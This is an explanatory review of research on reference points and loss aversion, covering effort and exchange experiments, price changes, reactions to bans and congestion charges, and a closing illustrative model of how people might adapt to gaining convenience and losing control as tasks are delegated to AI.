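The evidence for sinking in is weaker than it looks in the table. The top row includes people from other laboratories who chose between mugs and pens, so practice was not the only difference. The first Jerusalem experiment was a fairer test because it assigned the two kinds of practice at random, and it found a similar contrast with less certainty (p = 0.04). The second had no group with irrelevant practice, and the coin's influence rose only from 9 to 20 points, which could easily be chance. The prediction also has a problem, because a 5 in 6 chance of exchanging is just low enough that someone with η = 1 and λ = 3 who picks her best plan should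 behave the same as with a 1 in 6 chance. The 18-point rise in the bottom row is easier to explain if people don't always pick the best plan.

Heffetz also asked participants how likely the various outcomes felt, and the kind of practice made almost no difference to their answers. The groups chose differently, but there is no direct sign that the odds sank in further for one than for the other. Without such a sign, anyone whose experiment fails can say that the odds hadn't sunk in. To test the idea properly, a researcher needs a way to tell, before seeing what people choose, whether the odds have sunk in.

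The same approach didn't help in effort experiments. Heffetz repeated the version with $0 and $14, giving people either a 1 in 12 or a 5 in 12 chance of the $14. Among people who practised with the real odds, those with higher expectations earned slightly less ($5.86 against $6.42). In a second attempt, 120 people practised with a real coin, a real die and imaginary earnings on a screen. This time those with higher expectations earned more ($6.36 against $5.14), but the difference was still not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

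One possible reason is that the best plan is much harder to work out when a person can stop after any number of tables than when she can only keep or trade an item. Heffetz also suspects that people arrive with expectations about how hard they will work and how much money they will have that day, but that few arrive with plans for a free chocolate bar. But David Gill and Victoria Prowse found that expectations affected effort almost immediately when two people competed for a prize. Competition may make people care about the odds sooner, though nobody has tested this directly.

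### People who respond the other way

All these experiments looked for an average effect, on the assumption that everyone is loss averse. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) points out that gain-seeking people should react to higher expectations in the opposite direction from loss-averse people. If a group contains both, their reactions may partly cancel out, and a researcher may see no effect even though expectations matter to everyone.

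Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 500 students in San Diego decided how many rows of blurry Greek text they would copy out. To measure each student's λ, the researchers first offered 30 rates of pay. Some were certain, such as 20 cents a row, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents, which pays the same on average. A loss-averse student is willing to copy fewer rows at the uncertain rate because she expects to be disappointed if she gets the lower amount, while a gain-seeking student is willing to copy more.

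Each student then made two decisions that tested the effect of expectations. In both, she had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row and otherwise received either $20 or nothing, however much she worked. The chance of $20 was 5% in one decision and 45% in the other. The table shows the value of copying one more row under the model, with η = 1 and earnings below $20.

| λ | 5% chance of $20 | 45% chance of $20 |
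|---|---|---|
| 2 (loss averse) | 6 cents | 14 cents |
| 1 (neutral) | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 0.5 (gain-seeking) | 12 cents | 8 cents |

The loss-averse student works harder when she has a good chance of $20, because her earnings from copying would then feel like falling short, and each row she copies reduces the shortfall. The gain-seeking student enjoys coming out ahead more than she minds falling short, so she works harder when the alternative is probably nothing and each row adds to a possible gain.

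On average, students chose to do about 30% more work when they had the better chance of $20 (0.26 on a logarithmic scale), counting the ten rows that everyone had to copy. This agrees with Abeler and colleagues' result. Hints about a normal amount of work are less of a problem here, because every student made both decisions and saw both possible sums each time.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues could estimate λ for 453 of the students. The average was 1.65, but 29% were gain-seeking, with a λ below 1. As the model predicts, students with a higher λ tended to respond more strongly to the better chance of $20, though the correlation was weak (0.18). The model also predicts that gain-seeking students work less when their expectations are high, but on average they worked slightly more. Loss-averse students responded in the predicted direction, but less than their λ implied.

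If people's reference points were partly expectations and partly the status quo, everyone's response would be smaller, but gain-seekers should still work less rather than more. Errors in measuring λ are a more likely explanation for the gain-seekers' behaviour. For half of the students, the estimate was too imprecise to say whether λ was above or below 1, and only 11% were clearly gain-seeking, so some of the supposed gain-seekers were probably loss averse. Even so, Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that something besides expectations, such as what people pay attention to, may be affecting effort.

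### Opposite responses in an exchange task

The second experiment had 1,024 participants in Bonn and used two pairs of items: a USB stick and a set of pens, and a picnic mat and a thermos flask. Each person received one item from the first pair and rated both. Campos-Mercade and colleagues took an unusually strong preference for the item received as a sign of loss aversion, and for the other item as a sign of gain-seeking. They estimated that 24% of people were gain-seeking.

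Everyone then received an item from the other pair and chose whether to keep it or exchange it. Some people were certain to get their choice. The rest faced a 50% chance that the experimenter would make them exchange the item even if they chose to keep it. A loss-averse person in this second group can't be sure of keeping her item, and the uncertainty exposes her to a possible loss. Choosing to exchange removes the uncertainty, so she should be more willing to exchange than someone who is certain to get her choice. A gain-seeking person should be less willing, because she likes the uncertainty.

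On average, the risk of a forced exchange had no effect, and about 38% of people in each group chose to exchange. This average hides the effect of expectations, which differed with λ. According to the estimated relationship, the risk of a forced exchange made people with a λ of 0.5 about 23 points less willing to exchange and people with a λ of 2 about 10 points more willing. The gain-seekers behaved as predicted here, unlike in the effort experiment.

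This is the best evidence so far that expectations can change behaviour in exchange tasks, because a reference point based only on ownership predicts no response from either loss-averse people or gain-seekers. Liking for a particular item can't easily explain the result either, since the ratings and the final choice involved different items. But the effect is modest, and taking λ into account explains only about 2% of the variation in people's choices. The response also changed direction at a λ of about 1.5, rather than at 1 as the model predicts, so mildly loss-averse people behaved more like gain-seekers.

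The finding helps explain some of the earlier failures, but not all. If about a quarter of the people in Heffetz and List's experiments were gain-seeking, the average effect of expectations may have been too small to detect. But nobody measured λ in those experiments, so we can't check this. A mixture of people also doesn't easily explain the dip that Gneezy and colleagues found. As the chance of $14 rose, loss-averse people should have worked steadily more and gain-seekers steadily less. Total effort could fall by a third and then recover only if the gain-seekers responded more strongly to the first increase in that chance and the loss-averse people to the second.

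Chapman and colleagues found about twice this share of gain-seekers outside universities, so the average effect of expectations there could be close to zero even if most people respond to them.

People who hate losing a bet may not especially mind a disappointing hourly wage, so researchers can't measure loss aversion in one setting and assume it holds in others. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also measured the San Diego students' λ using choices between money gambles. The share of gain-seekers was similar, at 28%, but they were often different people. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.09, and the λ from gambling did not predict how students responded to expectations about work.

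### Which reference point fits each person

People may also differ in what they compare an outcome with. Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu studied this in *Searching for the Reference Point* (2020) without changing people's expectations. They offered people a series of choices between gambles, with prizes of up to a week's salary, and worked out which reference point best explained each person's choices. Their method separated the reference point from other influences such as loss aversion.

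Baillon and colleagues found little support for reference points based on expectations. The two most common reference points in their study were the status quo and the security level, which is the largest amount a person can guarantee herself. If she has to choose between a gamble that pays at least $10 and one that pays at least $25, her security level is $25.

This is a serious challenge to Kőszegi and Rabin, because the stakes were high and the method did not depend on everyone having the same reference point. But people who face one unfamiliar gamble after another have little time to form expectations, so the result is more convincing for quick financial choices than for a salary or a holiday that someone has counted on for months. The security level also depends on the options a person has just seen, so it isn't a status quo reference point either.

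### A design that could settle the dispute

A better experiment would avoid the problems that made earlier ones hard to interpret. Participants should be able to see that their odds are random, so that they don't read them as hints. The researchers should measure λ beforehand in the same kind of task. They should also test more than two levels of expectation, since Gneezy and colleagues would have missed the dip if they had used only the lowest and highest. Finally, they should decide in advance which version of the model they are testing, because otherwise they can explain effort that rises, falls or stays the same by choosing a different equilibrium.

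The registered trial *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence* takes a promising approach to part of this question. If people care about the distance between an outcome and a reference point, raising both by the same amount should leave their choices unchanged, so raising one should have an equal and opposite effect to raising the other. For example, if raising a safe payment by 20 cents makes people 3 percentage points less likely to gamble, raising the true reference point by 20 cents should make them 3 points more likely to gamble. If raising the proposed reference point by that amount makes them only 1 point more likely to gamble, it is probably the wrong one.

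In the trial's investment game, people start with about $11 to $12 and make 50 choices between a safe amount and a gamble that pays 45 cents more or 43 cents less. The trial makes small random changes to their balance and the safe amount to test whether they compare the outcome with the money they started with or with their latest balance. Another group sees an extra balance that moves like an index fund but doesn't affect their earnings, which tests whether merely seeing a number makes it a reference point.

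The other two parts test expectations. In one, people can do extra work for better odds, and in the other they choose between two gambles. In each part, both options include the same possible payment, and the researchers vary its size. Someone who compares her result with what she expected may change her choice when this payment changes, even though it is the same whichever option she picks.

With this method, the researchers don't need to know anyone's λ, because the two effects should offset each other for both loss-averse and gain-seeking people. But if these two groups respond in opposite directions, both effects could average to zero and still appear to offset each other. The plan therefore includes a check that each effect differs from zero. This would prevent two zero effects from counting as a success, but it couldn't show whether people had ignored the reference point or their responses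 had cancelled out.

The registered plan contains no results. Its effort task could be more informative if the researchers first measured each person's λ and varied how long people knew the odds before choosing, from a few minutes to several days. Campos-Mercade and colleagues' explanation would gain support if only loss-averse people worked harder after a rise in expectations, and gain-seekers worked less. If both responses grew over several days, Heffetz would have much better evidence that expectations need time to sink in.

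## Does the asymmetry hold outside stock trading?

Most of the evidence that people adapt more to gains than to losses comes from real or hypothetical investors. An investor whose stock has fallen can hope it will recover and can avoid looking at the price. Someone who has to pay more for lunch, or who can no longer smoke in the park, has less chance to do either. If the asymmetry is general, it should also appear in cases like these.

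### Price rises at vending machines

In *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) experimented with prices at 818 vending-machine locations in the United States. The machines sell fresh food for about $7.75 an item, in places such as offices and hospitals where they have little direct competition. Prices had been stable for more than eight months. Xu then kept them the same at 367 locations and raised them by 3% at 286 and by 6% at 165, for three to six months.

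Customers see the prices only after they switch on the machine's screen, so Xu could count arrivals separately from purchases. Where prices rose by 3% in August 2024, arrivals dropped sharply and then recovered over the following months. The share of arriving customers who bought something also dropped and was still lower at the end. Total sales stayed roughly flat.

Xu's explanation is that customers first saw the higher price as a loss and then got used to it. The pattern of arrivals fits this explanation. The lasting drop in the share who bought something doesn't contradict it, because a customer who no longer feels a loss still pays more for the same salad and may buy it less often. Xu doesn't estimate exactly how long the recovery took.

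In March and April 2025, Xu cut prices at some machines in every group to 93% of the original level on Mondays and Tuesdays from 3 to 5 p.m. Customers at these machines all paid the same discounted price, but the discount should have seemed larger to those who were used to paying more. In the first four weeks, a 10% higher past price was associated with about 2.8% more revenue. In the next four weeks, there was no clear difference. Xu concludes that customers had begun to compare prices with the discounted one.

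Customers took months to get over a price rise, but the pleasure of a bargain wore off in about a month. This looks like the asymmetry, but the comparison isn't fair because the first result is about how many people came to the machines and the second is about differences in revenue between groups. Customers who stay away after a price rise also have few chances to get used to the new price. It is a little odd, too, that the discount wore off so quickly, since the machines charged their usual prices for all but four hours of the week. A proper test would need some machines where the usual price fell by 3% or 6% and stayed there.

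In *Reference-Dependent Demand and Reference Price Persistence*, Sonti (2026) registered a plan to ask 1,000 Americans more directly. Each person names a grocery product and its usual price, then imagines finding it 20% more expensive on the next shopping trip. Half say what price they would expect from then on, and half say what price would feel normal. The difference between the two groups' answers should help show whether people can expect a price to last while it still feels too high.

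Suppose the product goes from $5 to $6 and a shopper says $5.50 would feel normal. In Sonti's formula, which uses proportions rather than dollars, her θ is about 0.48 per trip. If she shops once a week and keeps adjusting at that rate, she will have adapted to about 95% of the increase after four weeks. A monthly shopper with the same θ would need four months.

The plan has no matching question about a 20% price cut, so it can't show whether people adapt to price rises and price cuts at different speeds. It includes price cuts elsewhere, but only to measure how much people would buy. Adding the matching question would make the plan a useful test of the asymmetry.

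### Losses that grow and last

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 111 students at a Dutch university held an imaginary stock that started at $33.61. It lost between 5% and 40% of its value in the first few periods, stayed fairly steady, and then dropped again. After each period, the students named the price that would satisfy them and the price at which they would sell. If a student's satisfactory price fell from $37 to $35, for example, Lee and colleagues inferred that her reference point had fallen by $2.

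The study reports that students adapted more when their total loss was larger and when they had been losing for longer. The size of the loss mattered much more than the time (coefficients of 0.52 and 0.10). Time may have mattered so little because the ten periods took place within one laboratory session.

The result for size is hard to interpret. A reference point that falls by $4 after a $10 loss has moved further than one that falls by $1.50 after a $2 loss, but it has covered a smaller share of the loss. The direction of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. Lee and colleagues define adaptation as the current price minus the reference point, so zero means complete adaptation and a negative number means a student still sees a loss. Elsewhere, they record a larger loss as a more negative price change. If they kept to both conventions, the positive coefficient would mean that larger losses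 left students further from complete adaptation, which is the opposite of their conclusion.

The effect of time is some evidence that people keep adapting to a loss after the first adjustment. But every student lost money, so the experiment can't show whether they would have adapted faster to a gain.

### When a restriction takes effect

A ban usually stays in place, unlike a loss on a stock, which may be recovered. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's attitudes in the days just before and just after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force. Laurin also surveyed Ontario smokers twice about what share of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to ban it. Those who took the second survey after the ban began gave a lower figure for their earlier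 smoking than they had the first time. Those who took it just before the ban didn't change their answers.

The third study followed 621 Americans around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They rated his presidency more favourably in the three days after it began than they had beforehand. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that this was also true of people who had wanted another candidate or who thought he performed badly at the inauguration. According to the Association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, it made no difference whether they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

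These results are hard to explain under any of the three views of how reference points move. Americans had known since November who would be president, so a reference point based on expectations should have moved well before January. A six-month average of past experience would hardly move in three days. And if people were slow to adapt to losses, those who had wanted another candidate shouldn't have felt better about the result so soon.

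But Laurin measured opinions, not reference points. A smoker may decide that she never much enjoyed smoking on patios. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, this lowers the consumption utility of what she has lost, and her reference point needn't move. Lifting the ban could distinguish these explanations. She would feel a gain if her reference point had moved, but very little if she had stopped caring about patios. Laurin also surveyed people only within days of each change, so the improvement may not have lasted.

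Surveys of other smoking bans cover longer periods and show less dramatic results. *Evaluating a tobacco-free university policy* found that support for a campus ban among staff who smoked at a university in Lebanon rose from 66% at the start to 73% a year later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who wanted exceptions fell more clearly, from 79% to 59%. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* found that Scottish bar workers became more favourable to a smoking ban on most questions, including whether it was bad for business. They may have changed their views because they learned that the ban did less harm than they had feared, rather than because they adapted to it.

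### Whether the loss looks final

People sometimes resist a restriction and want the forbidden thing even more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people's reaction depends on how certain the restriction is. Those who read about a restriction that was sure to come viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did and cared less about the freedom they would lose. Those who read about the same restriction when it was not certain to come viewed it less favourably than the comparison group and cared more about that freedom.

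One experiment was about lower speed limits in cities. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting a restriction is pointless when nobody can change it. If there is some chance of defeating it, wanting the freedom more gives people a reason to fight.

Attention also matters. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

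This offers another explanation for the results with stocks. A fall in price isn't final while the investor still owns the stock, so she may be slow to adjust her reference point because she thinks the loss could be temporary, rather than because it is a loss. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the stock experiments by Arkes and colleagues, a forced sale should have made a loss look more final, but it increased adaptation only among the American students.

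### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into or out of the inner city in January 2006. This was a trial, and the city held a referendum on it that September. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, used six surveys to follow public opinion:

| Survey | Stage | Would vote for the charge, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
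| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Shortly after the permanent charge began | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

Among drivers who paid the charge often, support rose from a low of 15% to 53%.

Support for the charge more than tripled even among people who thought it had no effect on congestion, so seeing the roads clear doesn't fully explain the change. Traffic into and out of the centre did fall by about a fifth, but people's beliefs about the benefits changed only a little, and by 2011 they were back to about where they had been in 2004.

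Eliasson mentions loss aversion as another possibility. Suppose the charge costs a driver $3 a day and saves her $2 worth of time. The table includes only gains and losses, with λ = 2.

| What she is used to | Value of having the charge | Value of not having it | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow roads and no charge | 2 − 6 = −4 | 0 | no charge |
| Faster roads and no charge | −6 | −4 | no charge |
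| Faster roads and the charge | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | the charge |

In the middle row, the driver has adapted to the gain but not to the loss. She takes the faster roads for granted, still resents paying and would vote against the charge. She changes her mind only once she is used to paying too. So if loss aversion explains the change in Stockholm, many of the frequent payers must have adapted to the loss.

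This can't be the whole explanation. People who saw no effect on congestion, and so had no time savings to lose, also became more favourable to the charge, as did people without cars, who had never paid it. Eliasson thinks people often judge an unfamiliar policy by linking it to something they already have an opinion on. They may have thought of the charge as a tax at first and later as an environmental measure.

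Support also rose before the charge was final. By April 2006 it was 19 points higher than just before the trial, although voters could still abolish the charge in September. Support had fallen during 2005 as the trial approached, even among people who didn't expect to pay. Having the charge in force seems to have mattered more than making it permanent.

People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in a 2007 survey, only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006. People's later accounts of how much they minded a change, or how quickly they got over it, may therefore be unreliable.

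### Other cities and other laws

Gothenburg showed a similar pattern to Stockholm. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) concluded that attitudes there improved mainly because of status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than people had expected. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) reached a similar conclusion from data on four cities.

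*The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that both Swedish cities later raised their peak charges, Gothenburg by 22% in 2015 and Stockholm by 75% in 2016, when Stockholm also began to charge drivers on a bypass. Support declined slightly after these changes, according to *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*. Perhaps people had got used to the old charge and saw the increase as a new loss.

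New Yorkers have been slower to accept their city's $9 charge, and support did not rise steadily in the first months as it did in Stockholm. In December 2024, before the charge began, 29% of voters in the state supported it and 51% opposed it (NY1, 2025). By March 2025, city voters wanted to keep it by 42% to 35%, but suburban voters wanted to scrap it by 48% to 30%. Statewide, Siena College (2025) found that voters favoured scrapping it by 41% to 39% in May and by 44% to 37% in a poll published on 1 July. The December question was worded differently, so the size of the early shift is uncertain.

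Status quo bias may also be stronger for freedoms than for bans. Hamrak and Simonovits (2026), in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, compared opinions about real drugs with opinions about imaginary ones that had the same properties. Support for keeping a legal drug legal was about 39 points higher than for its imaginary equivalent, while support for legalising an illegal drug was about 13 points lower. If a legal drug counts as a freedom people have and an illegal one as a freedom they have lost, people seem to get more attached to freedoms than they get used to losing them. But legal and illegal drugs differ in many other ways, and the survey can't show how quickly people formed these opinions.

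### Stronger reactions and slower adaptation

De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2018) found in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* that people's well-being was more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth. They used surveys from more than 150 countries, answers from 2.3 million Americans and four decades of European data.

If losses weigh more than gains, a recession will have a larger effect than a boom even when people adapt to both at the same speed. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that people are slower to get used to a recession. The table shows the gain–loss utility from a lasting 2% rise or fall in income, with λ = 2. After a rise, people keep half of their old reference point each year (θ = 0.5).

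| Years since the change | Rise | Fall, same speed (θ = 0.5) | Fall, slower adaptation (θ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.6 |

If people adapt to both at the same speed, the loss always feels twice as strong as the gain. If they adapt more slowly to the loss, it feels twice as strong at first, about three times as strong after a year and five times as strong after two. A single figure for sensitivity can't show that the speeds differ, because a researcher would have to see the ratio grow over time.

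Slower adaptation to losses could also produce a figure close to two without any loss aversion. If λ = 1 and people keep half of their old reference point each month after a gain but three-quarters of it after a loss, then over the first twelve months a loss would feel, on average, nearly twice as strong as a gain of the same size. The finding of De Neve and colleagues therefore fits slower adaptation to losses, but it fits loss aversion alone equally well. Some people also lose their jobs in recessions, which may hurt for reasons that have little to do with reference points.

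Xu estimated a λ of 2.96 for the vending machine customers, so they were strongly loss averse. The average price they had seen in the past 30 days explained their behaviour better than the other averages Xu tried, which implies that they adjusted within weeks. Strong loss aversion can therefore go with fairly quick adaptation. But Xu assumed the same rule for price rises and price cuts, so the result doesn't show whether customers adapt to one faster than the other.

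### What would settle the question

The asymmetry is clearest for stocks, when people can still hope to win back their losses. It seems to weaken or disappear for charges and bans already in force, although most of that evidence is about whether people approve of them. None of these studies shows people adapting faster to a loss than to an equal gain, because none followed people through both.

Researchers could settle this with panel data, which follow the same people over time, if they measured the reference point itself. They could raise the price of a regular purchase by 10% for some customers and cut it by 10% for others, then ask every week what price feels normal. They should start asking before anyone hears about the change, to see whether people begin to adjust when they get the news or only when they pay.

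The study should run for at least several months, because slow adaptation and incomplete adaptation look the same at first. The researchers should also tell half of each group that the new price is permanent and the other half that it is under review. If customers adapt more slowly to the rise in both cases, the asymmetry probably holds generally, at least for prices. If they adapt more slowly only when the rise is under review, the stock experiments may have shown how people respond to a loss they think they can still reverse.

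## What each view predicts when AI adds convenience and reduces human control

Unlike a price rise, which is only a loss, handing a task to an AI system usually brings both a gain and a loss, because the person saves time and effort but makes fewer decisions. Suppose a shop owner lets an AI system answer her customers, then order her stock, and a year later set her prices. She may stop noticing the time she saves but still mind the decisions she no longer makes, or she may come to see the whole arrangement as normal. The three views of how reference points move predict different outcomes, and these predictions matter most when people lose control in many small steps.

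### Small steps that add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence over society this way, without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would lose their bargaining power and governments would need their citizens less, much as some states funded by oil revenue do now.

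People can lose control to AI without anyone intending it, because each step is useful to whoever takes it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials may fall behind one that uses AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how chatbot use can disempower people, describes a likely halfway stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work can drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it.

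Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice and stop a loss of human control, because incomes could grow and public services improve while human influence shrinks. People have also never seen an economy that didn't need them, so they may not realise how much that need protects them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority.

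Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario leaves out opposition. In it, feedback only speeds up the decline, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious resistance. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, which could redirect or reverse the spread of AI, or set off major conflict.

Reference points are relevant to one part of this disagreement, which is whether people would keep minding the loss of control. They can't show whether people who mind could do anything about it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition can push a company or country to delegate more to AI even if most of its people are unhappy about it.

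### Separate reference points for convenience and control

Because Kőszegi and Rabin's formula treats each dimension separately, the shop owner can have one reference point for convenience and another for control. The model below combines this idea with the θ rule, in which θ is the share of the old reference point that a person keeps each period. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an established theory. It measures convenience and control by their consumption utility, so a unit of either is worth the same to the owner.

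In each period, new delegations add d units of convenience and remove d units of control. Her reference points move towards what she has now rather than what she expects. With θ at 0.3 for convenience and 0.8 for control, she adapts much faster to the gain than to the loss.

Each period, the change widens the gap between her current level and her reference point by d. She then adapts, which leaves a share θ of the gap:

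new gap = θ × (old gap + d)

The gap stops growing when the new gap equals the old one. Solving for that point gives:

steady gap = θd / (1 − θ)

The steady gap is about 0.43d for convenience and 4d for control. The table shows how the gaps develop if the changes continue for 20 periods and then stop.

| | Felt gain in convenience | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 period | 0.30d | 0.80d |
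| After 5 periods | 0.43d | 2.69d |
| After 20 periods | 0.43d | 3.95d |
| 1 period after the changes stop | 0.13d | 3.16d |
| 5 periods after they stop | 0.00d | 1.30d |
| 10 periods after they stop | 0.00d | 0.42d |

She soon takes each new convenience for granted, but her expectations about control always lag about four periods behind. If losses count double, she feels a loss of control of 8d and a gain in convenience of only 0.43d. So if people adapt faster to gains than to losses, the model predicts lasting discontent about control rather than quiet acceptance. After the changes stop, the felt loss of control takes ten more periods to shrink to the size of the gain in convenience she felt while they continued.

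In the model, taking a convenience for granted is part of the reason a person complains about losing control, because the convenience no longer gives her much pleasure to set against the loss. This may seem surprising, since people who quickly take conveniences for granted might be expected to drift into dependence without complaint.

Lasting discontent wouldn't prove that people adapt more slowly to losses, though, because we'd also expect it if they adapted to gains and losses at the same speed. If θ is 0.5 for both dimensions, both gaps settle at d. Since losses count double, she still feels worse off by d in every period, which is much less than the roughly 7.6d when she adapts more slowly to losses.

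### How strong the discontent would be

The steady gap depends on how fast control is falling, not on how much is already gone. Suppose she loses 100 units of control. If this takes 10 periods, the gap reaches about 36, but if it takes 100 periods, the gap never exceeds 4. The felt loss adds up to 400 over time in both cases, but in the slow case she never feels a large loss at any one moment. People who protest only when they feel a large loss might therefore never protest. Lasting discontent is compatible with the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, provided the decline is slow enough.

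The length of a period matters just as much. If θ = 0.8 is a monthly figure, she misses the control she has lost over roughly the last four months, which may not bother her much. If it is a yearly figure, she misses about four years' worth. The estimates of θ from taxi drivers and shoppers are for earnings and prices, and may not apply to control.

Felt loss is also a poor guide to whether the exchange is good for her. Suppose convenience rises by 1.5d per period while control still falls by d. Her consumption utility then grows by 0.5d every period, while her felt loss levels off. After about 15 periods, she is better off overall than when she started, even though she is just as discontented as before. If she instead values the lost control more than the added convenience, her consumption utility keeps falling, but her felt loss still levels off, so she doesn't become more alarmed.

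### If expectations set the reference point

On Kőszegi and Rabin's view, by contrast, a decline that the shop owner correctly expects brings no gain–loss utility, however long it goes on. If she expects no change and loses d units of control, she feels a loss of 2d. But her reference point catches up completely by the next period, so it never lags four periods behind.

Someone with rational expectations can't keep being surprised in the same direction forever. After several years of steadily losing control, she should expect to lose more. This view therefore predicts that discontent will fade while control is still falling. Both versions with a trailing reference point predict that discontent will last at least as long as the decline.

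In the 2009 version of the theory, people feel bad news itself as a loss. They would therefore feel a burst of discontent when they learned, for example, that AI would make most government planning decisions from 2030, but little discontent between pieces of bad news.

### What quiet acceptance would require

The model allows people to accept a loss of control quietly in several ways, even if they adapt slowly to losses in general.

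People might see the decline in control coming, but this would soften the loss only if beliefs set the reference point and people expect roughly the right loss. Someone who expects to lose three units of control and loses two will feel a gain, so gloomy forecasts could make a real loss feel like a relief. But Kulveit and colleagues think the scenario may involve kinds of harm that people can't easily recognise in advance, and it would be hard to form accurate expectations of those. Expecting a loss may not bring peace of mind either. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an actor and support worker in Germany who said AI's effects on society were "just going to happen" and described feeling powerless about them.

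People might also not experience control as separate from convenience. Kőszegi and Rabin apply their formula to each experience that people feel as distinct. If the shop owner gains 1.5 units of convenience, loses 1 unit of control and treats both as "how well the shop runs", she feels a gain of half a unit and no loss. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes a risk of this kind, that the immediate convenience of AI obscures how its widespread use gradually changes people's agency and skills.

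Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, found something close to this among 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers used diaries, interviews and visits to participants' homes and offices in spring 2025. Participants most often felt that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives. A parent in Singapore who had used it to learn about autism no longer felt "out of control" when dealing with clinicians. Fewer people felt better able to deal with or influence large institutions, and those who felt more capable personally rarely felt more powerful in society.

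If AI gives people more control over their own affairs while reducing what they can decide together, someone who doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of control may notice only an improvement. Many of the study's participants did worry about losing skills, becoming dependent or seeing jobs disappear, but these worries didn't outweigh the benefits they felt, and they didn't plan to use AI less. Because the participants had chosen to use chatbots every day, the study may have missed people who felt a loss of control early on and stopped using them.

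Other people do treat control as something separate. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiations with AI help, most people who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them said they wanted to keep full control. The study suggests that losing the decision may matter more to people than the money they could gain by delegating it, although some participants may have distrusted the AI. Perhaps people notice control over a decision in front of them more easily than control they exercise through elections, courts or markets. If so, they are more likely to quietly accept losing the kinds of influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about most.

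A loss of control would still be a loss if people didn't notice it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes loss of human agency as people delegating key decisions to AI, which may leave them feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or less able to think for themselves. If people don't experience control as a separate dimension, they could suffer the last two harms without feeling disempowered.

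Finally, new generations might start from a lower level of control, but this makes less difference than it seems to, because older people adapt too. Suppose control falls by one unit a year for 30 years. Someone who grows up at the end of that time never had the 30 lost units and won't miss them. With θ = 0.8 a year, an older person has also stopped comparing her life with that of 30 years ago, and feels a loss of only about four units. If control keeps falling at the same rate, the younger person will feel nearly the same loss within 10 or 15 years.

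Generational change matters much more if people hardly adapt. With θ = 0.95 a year, the older person feels a loss of about 15 units after 30 years, while the young person begins at zero. Older people would then feel most of the discontent, and much of it would disappear as they died.

There is little evidence on this so far. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that older adults start with a more settled distinction between people and machines than younger ones, who grew up with software that talks. Older people may therefore find it more unsettling to change their minds about that distinction. This hypothesis concerns whether people see AI as having a mind, and their reference points for control may not follow the same pattern.

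### Why people may not go back

People may not take back control even if they go on feeling its loss. A one-off version of the exchange shows why. Suppose the shop owner can gain 1.5 units of convenience by giving up 1 unit of control. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the convenience is worth 1.5 in itself and another 1.5 as a gain, or 3 in all. Giving up the control subtracts 1 in itself and another 2 as a loss, also 3, so the offer is just acceptable and she takes it.

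Later she considers undoing it. What this is worth to her depends on which of the new levels she has come to see as normal:

| What now feels normal | Value of regaining control | Cost of giving up convenience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither new level | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 0 |
| Only the lower control | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | −1 |
| Only the added convenience | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | −1.5 |
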